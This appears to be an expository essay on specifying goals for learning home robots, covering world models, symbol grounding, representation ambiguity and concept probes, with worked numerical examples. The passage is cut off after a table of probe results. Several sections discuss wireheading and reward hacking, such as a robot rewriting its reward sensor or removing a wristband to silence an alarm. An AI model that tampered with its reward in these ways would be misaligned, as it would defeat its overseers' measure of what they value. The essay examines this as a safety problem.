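# Specifying goals for an embodied agent that builds its own model of the world

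## Embodied agents, world models and goals

An embodied agent is a system that learns and acts through a particular body in an environment. Animals and some robots are embodied agents. Specifying a goal for such an agent means settling what it will try to bring about. With a simple machine, the designer can do this in terms the machine already contains. A thermostat, for example, stores the room's temperature as a number, and the designer sets another number for it to reach. An agent that forms its own concepts through sensing and acting has no such terms ready for the designer to use. The designer does not know in advance what its concepts will be or which part of its internal machinery will represent them. This raises two questions for robotics, cognitive science and AI safety: how serious the obstacle is, and whether the way evolution gives animals their goals shows a way around it.

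The makers of a home robot might want it to keep an elderly woman from harm in the flat where she lives alone. In this example, the robot has cameras, microphones, wheels, an arm and pressure sensors in its gripper. It learns about the flat by operating there, including which floor gets slippery, which cupboard sticks and how the woman sounds when she is tired. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) point out in *Position*, a paper calling for more research on embodied AI, that a service robot trained entirely in a simulator may act wrongly when it meets objects and behaviour in a real household that its training never contained. The robot therefore has to keep learning after delivery, and its makers cannot list in advance the concepts it will end up with.

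### Three senses of "embodied"

"Embodied" has no settled meaning. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguished six notions of embodiment in the literature. Under the loosest, a system is embodied if it and its surroundings can disturb each other, so a granite outcrop in the Antarctic wind qualifies. Three narrower senses matter for specifying goals.

By the simplest definition, an agent is embodied if sensors and motors connect it to the physical world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a similar requirement when he argued that an intelligent system needs representations tied to the world through sensors and actuators. A robot vacuum cleaner meets this definition, but the boundary is not sharp. Ziemke found it hard to say exactly how a sensor differs from any other channel of disturbance. Paolo and colleagues list perception, action, memory and learning as the components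 of an embodied agent, and they would count a network router that adapts to its traffic.

In a stronger sense of embodiment, an agent's concepts depend on its body and on what has happened to that body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* calls this thesis "conceptualization". It holds that the properties of a body limit the concepts an organism can acquire, so differently built organisms would understand the same surroundings differently. If the concept of grasping an idea grows out of grasping things by hand, we should not expect a robot without a gripper to have it. To show the importance of acting, Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two kittens received the same visual input from a carousel that only one of them controlled. The kitten in control developed normal vision and the passive one did not. The experiment is good evidence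 that acting matters to how perception develops, but much weaker evidence that creatures with different bodies end up with different concepts. Ziemke makes a related complaint that saying hands and legs are essential to human-like thought does not explain why they would be.

The most demanding sense of embodiment applies only to living things. It goes back to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. On their view, a living system maintains itself by continuously producing its own components, while a machine gets its parts and rules from somebody else. Ziemke concludes that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside if the system does not already contain it. If he is right, the home robot has no goals of its own whatever its makers do, which would end the inquiry. But he restricts the point to current technology and allows that self-repairing materials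 might one day change it. He also objects that equating cognition with life avoids the question of what makes the cognition of humans and higher animals interesting. The difficulty of specifying goals does not depend on equating the two. It arises for any agent that has sensors and motors and whose concepts come from the history of its body, including the home robot, which is not alive.

### Embodied and embedded

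*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent "embedded" if it is physically part of the environment it reasons about, which is a different property from being embodied. The paper illustrates this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is too small to store an accurate model of everything around her, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as the rest of the world. Much of the formal theory of rational agents describes agents like Alexei. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run, weighs every computable environment it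 might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but is not itself part of any of those environments.

The home robot is in Emmy's position. Dust settles on its cameras, and the unit that computes its reward may sit in a box in the hallway, within reach of its own arm. Embodiment has to do with where an agent's concepts come from, embeddedness with where the agent itself is. A trading program that reasons about the world economy is part of that economy, and so embedded, without having a body to learn through. (Cognitive scientists also call an agent embedded when it lightens its mental work by arranging its surroundings. Children find a quarter of eight more easily, for instance, when they have pie pieces to move about.)

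### World models, hand-built and self-organised

To look after anyone, the robot has to predict the results of its actions. A world model is the part of an agent that makes these predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to philosophical accounts of mental models, beginning with Kenneth Craik's in 1943, and warns that the term now means different things in different fields. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) identify two core components: latent states (features of the environment that the agent cannot observe directly) and a transition model of how those states change when the agent acts. In their example, which suits a home robot, someone asks the agent to pass a cup and to be careful because the cup is fragile. To comply, the agent needs to represent where the cup is, whether it can reach that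 far, how the cup will behave when gripped, and what breaking it would mean to the people in the room.

The standard mathematical form has three parts, which Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, set out. Let $x_t$ be the sensor readings at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $z_t$ the internal state. Then

$$z_t \sim p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad x_t \sim p(x_t \mid z_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid x_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}).$$

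The left expression, the transition model, predicts the next internal state from the last state and the last action. The middle one predicts what the sensors will read if the world is in that state. The right one infers the present state from everything the agent has sensed and done so far. Training adjusts all three together, using an objective that has no terms for cups, people or harm. It reduces the error in the predicted readings and keeps the inferred states close to those the transition model predicted.

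Nothing in it specifies what $z$ is, either. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which $z$ may consist of pixels, objects, physical variables, learned features or only estimates of value, and the agent need not be able to turn it back into an image. MuZero, which plans by searching through a learned model, never reconstructs its observations. A designer who inspects such a model finds unlabelled arrays of numbers.

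In a hand-built model, an engineer writes down the variables herself, such as the resident's position and whether the stove is on, and a goal can then refer to them by name. Taniguchi and colleagues describe the models of older AI as a bird's-eye view of the world. A modern world model represents the world from the robot's point of view, which they liken to Uexküll's *Umwelt*, the surroundings of an organism as its own senses present them. Learned models attract engineers because they can simulate the response to alternative actions without anyone specifying the system's states beforehand, as Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) note in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* They add that the usual metrics, such as the clarity of a reconstructed image, do not test whether the model gets those responses right. A robot deciding whether to take a frail person by the elbow needs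 a model that predicts those responses correctly.

A world model is self-organised when the agent's own learning forms its concepts and no designer defines them. *SERKET* (2017), which presents an architecture for robot cognition, uses the word in this way. Its robots form concepts from sensory information they gain by interacting with things, and then attach words to those concepts. The words in turn change the concepts, so people can still influence a self-organised model through language.

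How much of its world model an agent builds for itself is also a matter of degree. Designers still choose the sensors, the network and the training objective. Animals do not start blank either. Pezzulo and colleagues report that grid cells, brain cells that fire in a regular lattice as an animal moves around, can be active before the animal has any experience of navigating. Most embodied AI today is far from fully self-organised. By their account, it learns mainly from data that people have selected and uses language as the basis for learning everything else, whereas humans acquire language late and attach it to a model they have already built by acting. They think it unclear whether the language-first route will run into fundamental limits, and possible that both routes lead to similar representations of some things, such as space. A robot that takes many of its concepts from human text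 presumably has a better chance of sharing some with its makers. Specifying goals should therefore be hardest for a robot that learns mostly by its own acting, and anyone making a general argument about "embodied agents" has to say which kind they mean.

### Four things called a goal

"The robot's goal is to keep her from harm" can mean at least four things.

A goal may refer to a utility function over states of the world, a rule that assigns each state a number for how good it is. The robot's makers have something like this in mind, since they prefer states in which the resident is well to states in which she lies injured, whether or not anybody measures the difference. For the robot to compute such a function, someone must define what a state is, and the robot has only the states of its own model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts this and proposes a "model-based utility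 function", which applies a procedure to whatever environment model the agent has learned. Errors in the model then become errors in the utility function, so the agent has to keep recomputing both as its experience grows.

A reward signal is a number that reaches the agent. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the agent adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected value of

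$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(t),$$

in which $R(t)$ is the reward at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. That is the textbook set-up as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives it. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. The signal itself is a physical event in a machine, and it can occur without the thing that the designer hoped it would track.

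A drive with a set point works differently, because what counts as rewarding changes with the state of the body. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defines reward as the approximate ability of an outcome to bring the body back to its internal balance. With a single regulated quantity $h$ and a set point $h^*$, the drive in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a study of salt appetite, has the form

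$$D(H_t) = |h^* - h_t|^{n/m}, \qquad r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the internal state, $K_t$ is the change that an outcome makes to it, and $m$ and $n$ are free parameters. Take the robot's battery, with a set point of 80 per cent and $n = m$. At 40 per cent, a charge of 20 points shrinks the deviation from 40 to 20 and earns a reward of 20. At 80 per cent the same charge earns minus 20. An animal has such drives before it has learned any concepts. Pezzulo and colleagues make much of this: in living things needs and goals are there from the outset, while in current AI somebody usually imposes them later.

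Finally, a goal may be a preference that the agent has learned. Active inference, a theory that treats both perception and action as ways of reducing surprise, represents preferences mathematically. In Taniguchi and colleagues' version, an agent chooses actions partly for the information they will yield and partly for a "pragmatic value", $\log p(x_{t+1:T} \mid C)$, which is high when the agent expects observations that its preferences $C$ favour. The formula does not specify where $C$ comes from. A designer can set it by hand, or the agent can learn it from experience, in which case the agent may come to favour things that it distinguishes but its designer does not.

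The makers' utility function, the reward, the drive and the learned preference can all diverge in a single situation. Suppose the makers give the robot a point of reward for every minute in which the fall alarm on the resident's wristband stays silent, and a drive that keeps its battery near 80 per cent. Over the winter, most of the silent minutes occur while she sits in her armchair, and the robot comes to prefer situations that its model groups with those. One night she takes the wristband off to wash, slips, and lies on the bathroom floor. Under the makers' utility function, this is close to the worst possible state. The robot still earns full reward, because the wristband is on a shelf and its alarm is silent. The battery is at 35 per cent, so the drive pulls the robot towards its charger. The armchair is empty, so the learned preference sends the robot looking for her. Only the learned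 preference helps her, and this is luck, because on another evening it would make the robot block her way to the kitchen.

The silent wristband is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what the makers favour. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalises how reward and utility can differ. A principal with true utility $u^*$ observes the state $s$ and emits an inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent sees only $r = d_s(\check{r})$, not $\check{r}$ itself, and the function $d_s$ depends on the state of the world, including the agent's own sensors. An agent that sets its reward sensor to report 1 for ever has made $d_s$ constant, so $r$ no longer carries any information about $u^*$. *AIXIjs* (2017) implements this problem in a small grid world, where one tile lets the agent rewrite its sensors so that every reward reads as roughly $10^{16}$, more than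 it could earn by playing as intended.

This kind of interference is called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from a badly chosen reward, where the measurement works as designed but captures the wrong thing. The wristband on the shelf is an example of a badly chosen reward, whereas the robot would be wireheading if it took the band off her wrist to keep it quiet. *AIXIjs* calls wireheading rational almost by definition for a learner that maximises its reward signal. The armchair example is a reason not to assume that every agent trained on reward is such a learner, since the robot came to prefer something that had accompanied the reward.

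### "Friendly"

The makers also want the robot to be friendly, that is, to act reliably in ways that are good for humans, including in situations the makers did not foresee. ("Reliably" can mean anything from a good track record to a proof.) The word entered the AI literature with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There "Friendly AI" refers to the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky says expressly that the term describes outward behaviour and does not imply any particular internal solution, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. Being fond of people is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a robot to be friendly in his sense.

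Yudkowsky also set conditions that make the standard hard to meet. A friendly system must not depend on having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected such safeguards to fail in the long run. It should not need explicit instructions for every possible situation, and it should be sensitive to what its programmers intended. He admitted early in the work that he had not yet answered what friendly behaviour consists in. He offered a rough summary, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but said he meant it for his fellow humans and not for a young AI. A human reader can work out what counts as coercion or harm from concepts she already has, but the home robot has no such concepts when it arrives in the flat.

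## The argument that a goal cannot be given from outside

The makers of the home robot could try to settle its goal before they ship it. They would write a line of code that to them means "keep the resident from harm" and install it beside the learning machinery. The argument that this cannot work has four steps:

1. An agent can pursue a goal only if it can evaluate it, which means telling outcomes that serve the goal from outcomes that do not.
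2. The agent evaluates outcomes in the terms of its own world model.
3. In a self-organised world model those terms do not exist at design time, and the designer cannot predict their form.
4. Therefore a goal written in the designer's terms refers to nothing in the agent.

The parts of the argument come from different sources. The second step comes from a dispute in the philosophy of mind about how symbols get their meaning, and results in machine-learning theory support some of the third. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, posed the problem for AI safety under the name "ontology identification", an ontology being the set of basic concepts in which someone describes the world. Their example is a goal that ought to be easy to specify. A system is rated by how much diamond there is after it has acted, and diamond is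 defined by its atomic structure. But the most general learning systems in the theory model the world as an arbitrary computer program that produces their observations, and no part of such a program is labeled "carbon atom". Somebody has to work out which features of the program count as atoms before the system can count any diamond. Soares and Fallenstein treat this as an open technical problem and ask which kinds of world model would make it solvable, which is a less pessimistic view than the conclusion of the four-step argument.

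### Why the goal has to be in the agent's terms

For an agent that plans, the first two steps are nearly a matter of definition. Such an agent, in internal state $z$, compares actions $a$ by the expected value

$$\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z, a)\, U(z'),$$

where $p$ is its transition model and $U$ is its utility function. $U$ has to accept $z'$ as its input. If the makers wrote $U$ for inputs such as "resident injured" and $z'$ is a list of 500 unlabelled numbers, the sum has no value and the robot cannot rank its actions.

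The philosophical version of this point is the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of the symbols in a formal system could be intrinsic to the system and not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His example was a Chinese dictionary. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells it, a system that has only the dictionary can keep looking up which strings of symbols follow other strings, but it will never reach anything outside the dictionary. The makers' line of code has the same problem. The makers know what "resident" stands for, but in the robot it is just a token, and adding a definition ("the human registered at this address") only adds more tokens. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to text. People can use the word "chair" in place of a chair because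 they have dealt with chairs, and a machine that has only the text lacks that connection.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also describes Harnad's proposed solution. An agent first needs to discriminate, which means judging whether two sensory inputs are the same and how much they differ. It also needs to identify an input as a member of a category. Harnad assigned these abilities to "iconic" and "categorical" representations, both still sensory. The names of the categories form a small set of grounded symbols, and all other symbols get their meaning by being composed from these. He expected a neural network to learn the categories. The second step of the argument is that, on this account, the robot could evaluate "keep the resident from harm" only if someone had built the phrase from categories that the robot had learned through its own sensors.

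Harnad was writing about AI that manipulates symbols, but a modern robot mostly manipulates arrays of numbers. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reports that several authors extend the grounding problem to other kinds of representation. The extension is clearly right for goals, because a row of numbers that the makers install as a goal needs to be connected to the rest of the robot as much as a word does.

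The philosopher John Searle thought that no connection of this kind would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for handling them. He can follow the instructions without understanding the language. Some critics answered that a computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs would understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle responded by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some of those the man hands out drive the legs, but he still understands nothing except the rules.

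If Searle is right, the home robot will never understand what harm is. That would matter for the philosophy of mind, but the robot's makers need only an internal state that varies with the resident's condition and guides the arm accordingly. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, rightly separates the hard problem of how physics gives rise to meaning, which he thinks involves conscious experience, from the easier problem of reproducing the function of meaning in an artificial agent. The argument about goals involves only the easier problem, so it doesn't require settling the Chinese room argument first.

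Müller's paper also exposes a weakness in the second step. He criticises a condition that Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo set for any solution to the grounding problem, "zero semantic commitment", which says that the agent may not start with innate meanings or have meanings uploaded from outside. Floridi proposes a simple device that follows walls because its sensor drives its motors in a suitable way. The device has no goal, but its internal states correlate with its actions, and Floridi counts those states as the beginnings of meaning. Müller replies that without a goal the device is not trying to do anything, so it cannot succeed or fail, and it cannot use its supposed symbols rightly or wrongly. In this respect it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun. In his view an agent must have goals before it can have meanings, and he notes that plants and protozoa have goals without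 having meanings.

If that is correct, some goals, such as the robot's battery drive, do not depend on a world model. The makers know at design time which wire carries the voltage reading, so they can write a rule for it that will work whatever concepts the robot later forms. A genome has to rely on rules of this sort because it is complete before the animal has learned anything. The second step therefore holds only for goals about things that no sensor reports directly, such as "keep the resident from harm". The makers can replace that goal with a rule about a sensor, as they did with the wristband alarm, but that rule is a proxy, and Soares and Fallenstein expect very capable agents to respond to such goals by wireheading.

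### Why the designer cannot know the terms in advance

The third step needs more than the remark that learning has not happened yet. A designer might know the learning algorithm and the flat well enough to work out what the robot will learn. The best-known result against this comes from research on disentangled representations, in which each learned number tracks one real factor of variation, such as an object's position or its colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, assume that independent factors $z$ generate the observations $x$ and that a network sees only $x$. They prove that if there are at least two factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $\hat z = f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

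$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The condition on the derivatives means that every new coordinate depends on every old one, so the new coordinates mix all the factors together. Yet the two descriptions imply the same observations:

$$P(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz = \int p(x \mid \hat z)\, p(\hat z)\, d\hat z.$$

A network given only $x$ cannot determine which description is the true one. For example, if two independent factors are normally distributed with equal spread, samples of them plotted against each other form a round cloud. Turning the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each axis now measures a blend of the two factors. The theorem extends this to distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform distribution on a square. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled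 Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with unlimited data.

Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with 50 random seeds for each setting. A random seed fixes the random features of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. The seed and the tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels giving the true factors. These results are more worrying for the robot's makers than the theorem is, because they concern what happens in practice. Two robots of the same design could end up with differently arranged concepts because they were trained with different random seeds.

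All of this concerns networks that look at images passively. The home robot acts, and it sees the results in order. That gives it more to go on, since it can push the cup and find out which features move together. It does not remove the ambiguity, though, as a short calculation shows. Take a robot with internal states $z_t$ and any one-to-one recoding $g$. Build a second robot with states $\hat z_t = g(z_t)$ whose transition and observation models are the first robot's, rewritten in the new code. Then for every sequence of actions

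$$\hat p(x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T-1}) = p(x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T-1}).$$

Both robots predict the same sensor readings for any given action, so no experiment in the flat could favour one code over the other. The learner's bias (its architecture, its starting weights and the kinds of solution its training favours) determines which code it learns.

The designer chooses much of that bias, so the third step goes further than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that observations alone do not fix the form of the concepts, but it does not rule out that a designer who also knows the bias could predict them. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit. If differently trained networks turned out to converge on similar concepts, the designer would be in a much better position to predict them. The safe reading of the third step is that designers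 cannot at present predict the form of learned concepts, and cannot infer it from the agent's success at prediction.

### One goal and three agents

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a robot's world model describes each situation with just two numbers. In agent A, the first number means "resident within reach" and the second means "hot object near". Agent A codes standing beside the resident's armchair as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and standing at the stove next to a hot pan as $(0.2, 0.8)$. The makers want the robot to stay close to the resident, so they install the goal vector $w = (1, 0)$, and the agent scores a situation $z$ by $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$. The armchair scores 0.9 and the stove scores 0.2, so agent A goes to the armchair.

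Agent B has learned the same two concepts in the opposite order, and it predicts its sensor readings exactly as well as A does. Given the same goal vector, it scores the armchair at 0.1 and the stove at 0.8, so it goes to the stove. Agent C has learned A's coordinates, rotated as in the theorem. If A's numbers are $z_1$ and $z_2$, then C's are $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, in that order. C predicts as well as A and B do.

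| Agent | Code for armchair | Code for stove | Scores under (1, 0) | Vector that would do what the makers want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.9 and 0.2 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.1 and 0.8 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.71, 0.57) | (0.71, −0.42) | 0.71 and 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |

Agent C is indifferent between the two situations. Its first number measures a combination of how near the resident is and how near the hot object is, and there is no word for that combination.

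The table also shows that the vector refers to the hot object in agent B, which contradicts the conclusion in the fourth step that a goal written in the designer's terms "refers to nothing in the agent". This is worse than referring to nothing. A robot with a meaningless goal would probably behave erratically during testing and its makers would notice, whereas agent B behaves sensibly while going efficiently to the wrong place.

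The last column shows that each of the three agents has some vector that expresses the makers' goal exactly. Such a vector always exists because the recodings are one-to-one and so lose no information. But until training is over, the makers do not know which vector to write.

"Refers to nothing" would be literally true of a different sort of agent. Suppose a fourth robot navigates by a heat sensor and has learned only one concept, "something warm nearby", which covers both the woman and the pan. Because it gives both situations the same code, no goal written in terms of its codes can distinguish them. This robot would predict less well than the others, but perhaps well enough for the chores it trained on. Changing the goal vector would not solve the problem, because the problem comes from the robot's body and history, as the stronger sense of embodiment would lead us to expect.

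### The dilemma

The makers seem to have two options, each with a drawback. One is to build the concepts by hand. An engineer computes the variable "resident within reach" from the distance to the wristband's radio and writes the goal in terms of it. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes classical AI as working this way, with the system's designer doing all the grounding. The goal then refers to exactly what the engineer chose, but the robot cannot improve on that choice. If the wristband is lying on the bathroom shelf, the robot will treat the resident as being there too.

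The makers can instead let the robot form its own concept of the resident from her face, her voice and the way she walks. This concept would still work if she lost the wristband, and concepts like it are the reason to want a learning robot. But the makers do not know where in the model the concept is or exactly what it covers, so they cannot write a goal that refers to it.

How much self-organisation the makers must give up depends on how many concepts the goal requires them to fix. The proof that data alone cannot settle the coordinates also indicates that labels or a suitable bias can. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, observes that supposedly unsupervised methods work to the extent they do because they already contain such biases, and suggests that supervision might be more effective than designing better biases. The makers could therefore supervise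 only the first coordinate, penalising the robot during training whenever that number differed from the measured distance to the wristband. This would rule out agents B and C, and the rest of the model could still organise itself.

Labels for "within reach" are easy to get because an instrument supplies them, although the supervised number may still come to track the wristband instead of the woman. No instrument measures harm, so somebody would have to judge thousands of situations, including awkward ones, such as whether it is harmful to stop her from climbing a stepladder that she has used for forty years. The dilemma is therefore much stronger for the goals that people most want a robot to have, such as avoiding harm, than for goals that we can measure.

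### The claim that goals arise with the agent

The argument so far has been about reference, that is, whether the makers' goal connects with the right thing in the robot. A more radical argument is that imposing a goal from outside, even one that connected perfectly, would undo the agent's self-organisation, because an agent's goals develop together with the agent.

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) gives the fullest account of this view. Weinbaum and Veitas object to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's standard definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, with the formation of problems. On this view, an agent that works on a goal somebody has already given it is not fully general. They add that a "universal goal" covering every possible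 goal would not help, because whatever the agent did to further some of those goals would set back others.

Weinbaum and Veitas replace the goal-seeking agent with a process they call individuation, following the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Many interacting elements gradually coordinate, boundaries form between them, and what we can call an agent with an environment emerges. Values form during the same process. Their illustration is a market in which several vendors sell the same good. The price differs from stall to stall at first, but it settles as buyers and sellers exchange information, without anyone setting it. Once values are stable, they help define the agent, and Weinbaum and Veitas say that identity and values "co-define each other".

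Weinbaum and Veitas hold that a given goal limits generality and that open-ended processes are hard to harness for a useful purpose. They list as questions for research whether such processes can be guided and whether they can be combined with goal-seeking systems. They stop short of the radical claim that, if an agent's values partly constitute it, overwriting them replaces the agent.

They are right to hesitate, because the step confuses restricting what an agent does with restricting the concepts it forms. A given goal narrows what an agent will do, but it need not prevent the agent from forming its own concepts. In MuZero, for example, the rules of the game determine what counts as winning, yet the program forms internal states that no designer defined. *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) describes experiments by the roboticist Luc Steels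 in which robots that communicated about coloured samples arrived at a consistent and stable set of meanings. Müller complains that the programmers supplied the standard of communicative success from outside. That complaint is fair if the question is whether the robots really understand, but it supports the point here, since the robots organised their own vocabulary while serving a standard that somebody else had set.

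A goal that is present from the start may even make the problem of reference easier. *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a forum post, contrasts systems whose goal guides every adjustment they make with systems that would learn as a baby seems to, building a model of the world without a particular task. A goal that guides learning pushes the system to represent whatever is relevant to that goal. Without that pressure, a model learned only through prediction may contain nothing that a goal added later could refer to.

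Animals are a harder case for the radical claim. Weinbaum and Veitas give natural evolution as their most significant example of open-ended intelligence, but evolution gives each animal innate drives, such as a taste for salt, and the animal organises its own world model around them. Defenders could reply that these drives are not external, since they came out of a self-organising process on a larger scale. But the individual animal had no part in that process, so its drives are as much given to it as a designer's would be, and they do not stop it from learning. The evidence from animals also favours Müller's argument that goals have to come before meanings over Weinbaum and Veitas's view that making sense of the world comes first and values emerge from it.

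Van Hateren gives a different reason to think an imposed goal would not last. In his theory, an organism contains an implicit estimate of its own fitness, $f_{\text{est}}$. The organism changes little when the estimate is high and makes larger random changes when it is low. Most of these changes fail, but the strategy works because the few successes multiply exponentially. Lineages whose estimate had no connection with their true rate of reproduction, $f_{\text{true}}$, died out. He argues that this history makes the estimate *about* fitness, and that the organism's other internal states get their reference from the part they play in the estimate.

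He then considers what happens when somebody replaces $f_{\text{est}}$ with an assigned goal, such as moving quickly across a floor. If humans decide which robots are copied, the goal can last, but the robots' goals and symbols remain parasitic on human ones. If the robots reproduce on their own, selection gradually turns the assigned goal into whatever helps them reproduce. The only way he sees to prevent this is to isolate the goal from the parts of the agent that learn and evolve, and he does not know whether anyone could maintain that isolation indefinitely.

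This is a serious warning for agents that copy themselves. The home robot does not copy itself, and its makers decide how many to build, so under van Hateren's theory its goals are parasitic on human goals. He counts that as a failure because he wants to explain how symbols could have meaning for the agent itself. The makers have no reason to mind, since they were trying to build a robot whose goals depend on theirs. They would have to worry about his second scenario if the robot's own learning rewarded parts of the robot for persisting, as reproduction rewards organisms, but he gives no argument that ordinary learning does this.

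The radical claim is therefore much weaker than the claim about reference. Supporting it would require an example of an agent that had been forming its own concepts and stopped, or broke down, because it was given a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas give no such example. Their paper is a philosophical proposal, and they leave a working simulation of open-ended intelligence for future work.

### Naming a goal and conveying one

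The argument about reference is sound within limits, mainly that it applies only to goals written down beforehand. It doesn't rule out the makers waiting until the robot has concepts and then conveying the goal through things the robot experiences.

Agents A, B and C show how this can work. Let all three finish learning. The makers then put each of them in the two situations and rate what they see, giving 0.9 for the armchair and 0.2 for the stove. Each agent looks for a vector $w$ that reproduces the ratings from its own codes. Agent C has to solve

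$$0.71\,w_1 + 0.57\,w_2 = 0.9, \qquad 0.71\,w_1 - 0.42\,w_2 = 0.2,$$

and finds $w \approx (0.71, 0.71)$. Agent A finds $(1, 0)$ and agent B finds $(0, 1)$. These are the vectors in the last column of the table. The makers gave all three agents the same ratings, never looked inside any of them, and did not need to know which code each had learned. Each agent did the translation itself.

Two ratings are enough to fix two unknowns, but a world model with a thousand numbers can reproduce two ratings, or even two hundred, in infinitely many ways. The learner's bias determines which one it adopts. The makers no longer have to find where the robot keeps its concepts, but they now depend on how it generalises from examples. For example, if the resident was sitting in her armchair in every situation they rated highly, "she is safe" and "the armchair is occupied" fit the ratings equally well.

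## Whether a learned concept can be found and pointed to

The ratings worked for agents A, B and C because the makers waited until each agent had finished learning. They could also find the internal state in the finished model that represents the resident's distress and attach the goal to it. The third step of the argument would still be true, since the concept did not exist at design time, but it would no longer prevent the makers from specifying the goal. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, published in 2022, proposes building a whole agent in this order. The designers first train a world model only to predict observations. They then search it for the human operator, infer what she values, and only after that connect the part that chooses actions.

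For this to work, the model must contain the concept, the makers must be able to locate it, and the concept must stay accurate once the robot starts using it to choose actions. These are separate conditions, and the evidence for the first is much better than the evidence for the last.

### Pointing by examples

The usual tool for locating a concept is a probe, a small classifier that someone fits to a network's internal states. The makers record the robot's internal state $z$ in situations they judge to be distress and in situations they judge to be calm. In the simplest version they average each group, giving $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and use the difference:

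$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \text{distress if } w \cdot z > \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu_+ + \mu_-).$$

The distress score $w \cdot z$ then defines the goal. The robot prefers actions whose predicted states have low scores.

Suppose two numbers in the model matter here, one for how close the resident is to the floor and one for how strained her voice sounds. The makers' recordings of distress all show falls, because the wristband alarm detects only falls, and they average $(0.9, 0.6)$. The calm recordings show her reading in her armchair and average $(0.1, 0.2)$. This gives $w = (0.8, 0.4)$ and a threshold of 0.56. The makers wanted $w$ to pick out "resident in distress", but two thirds of its weight is on how close she is to the floor. The robot will hurry over when she stretches on a mat and ignore her when she has chest pain in the armchair.

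After noticing this, the makers add recordings of both situations, as many of each as they already had of falls and of reading. The averages become $(0.5, 0.75)$ and $(0.5, 0.15)$, so the threshold is 0.27 and $w = (0, 0.6)$, which gives the floor no weight.

| Situation | Code | First probe (threshold 0.56) | Second probe (threshold 0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the armchair | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.16, calm | 0.12, calm |
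| Fallen and calling out | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.96, distress | 0.36, distress |
| Stretching on a mat | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.76, distress | 0.06, calm |
| Chest pain in the armchair | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.44, calm | 0.54, distress |
| Unconscious on the floor | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.72, distress | 0.00, calm |

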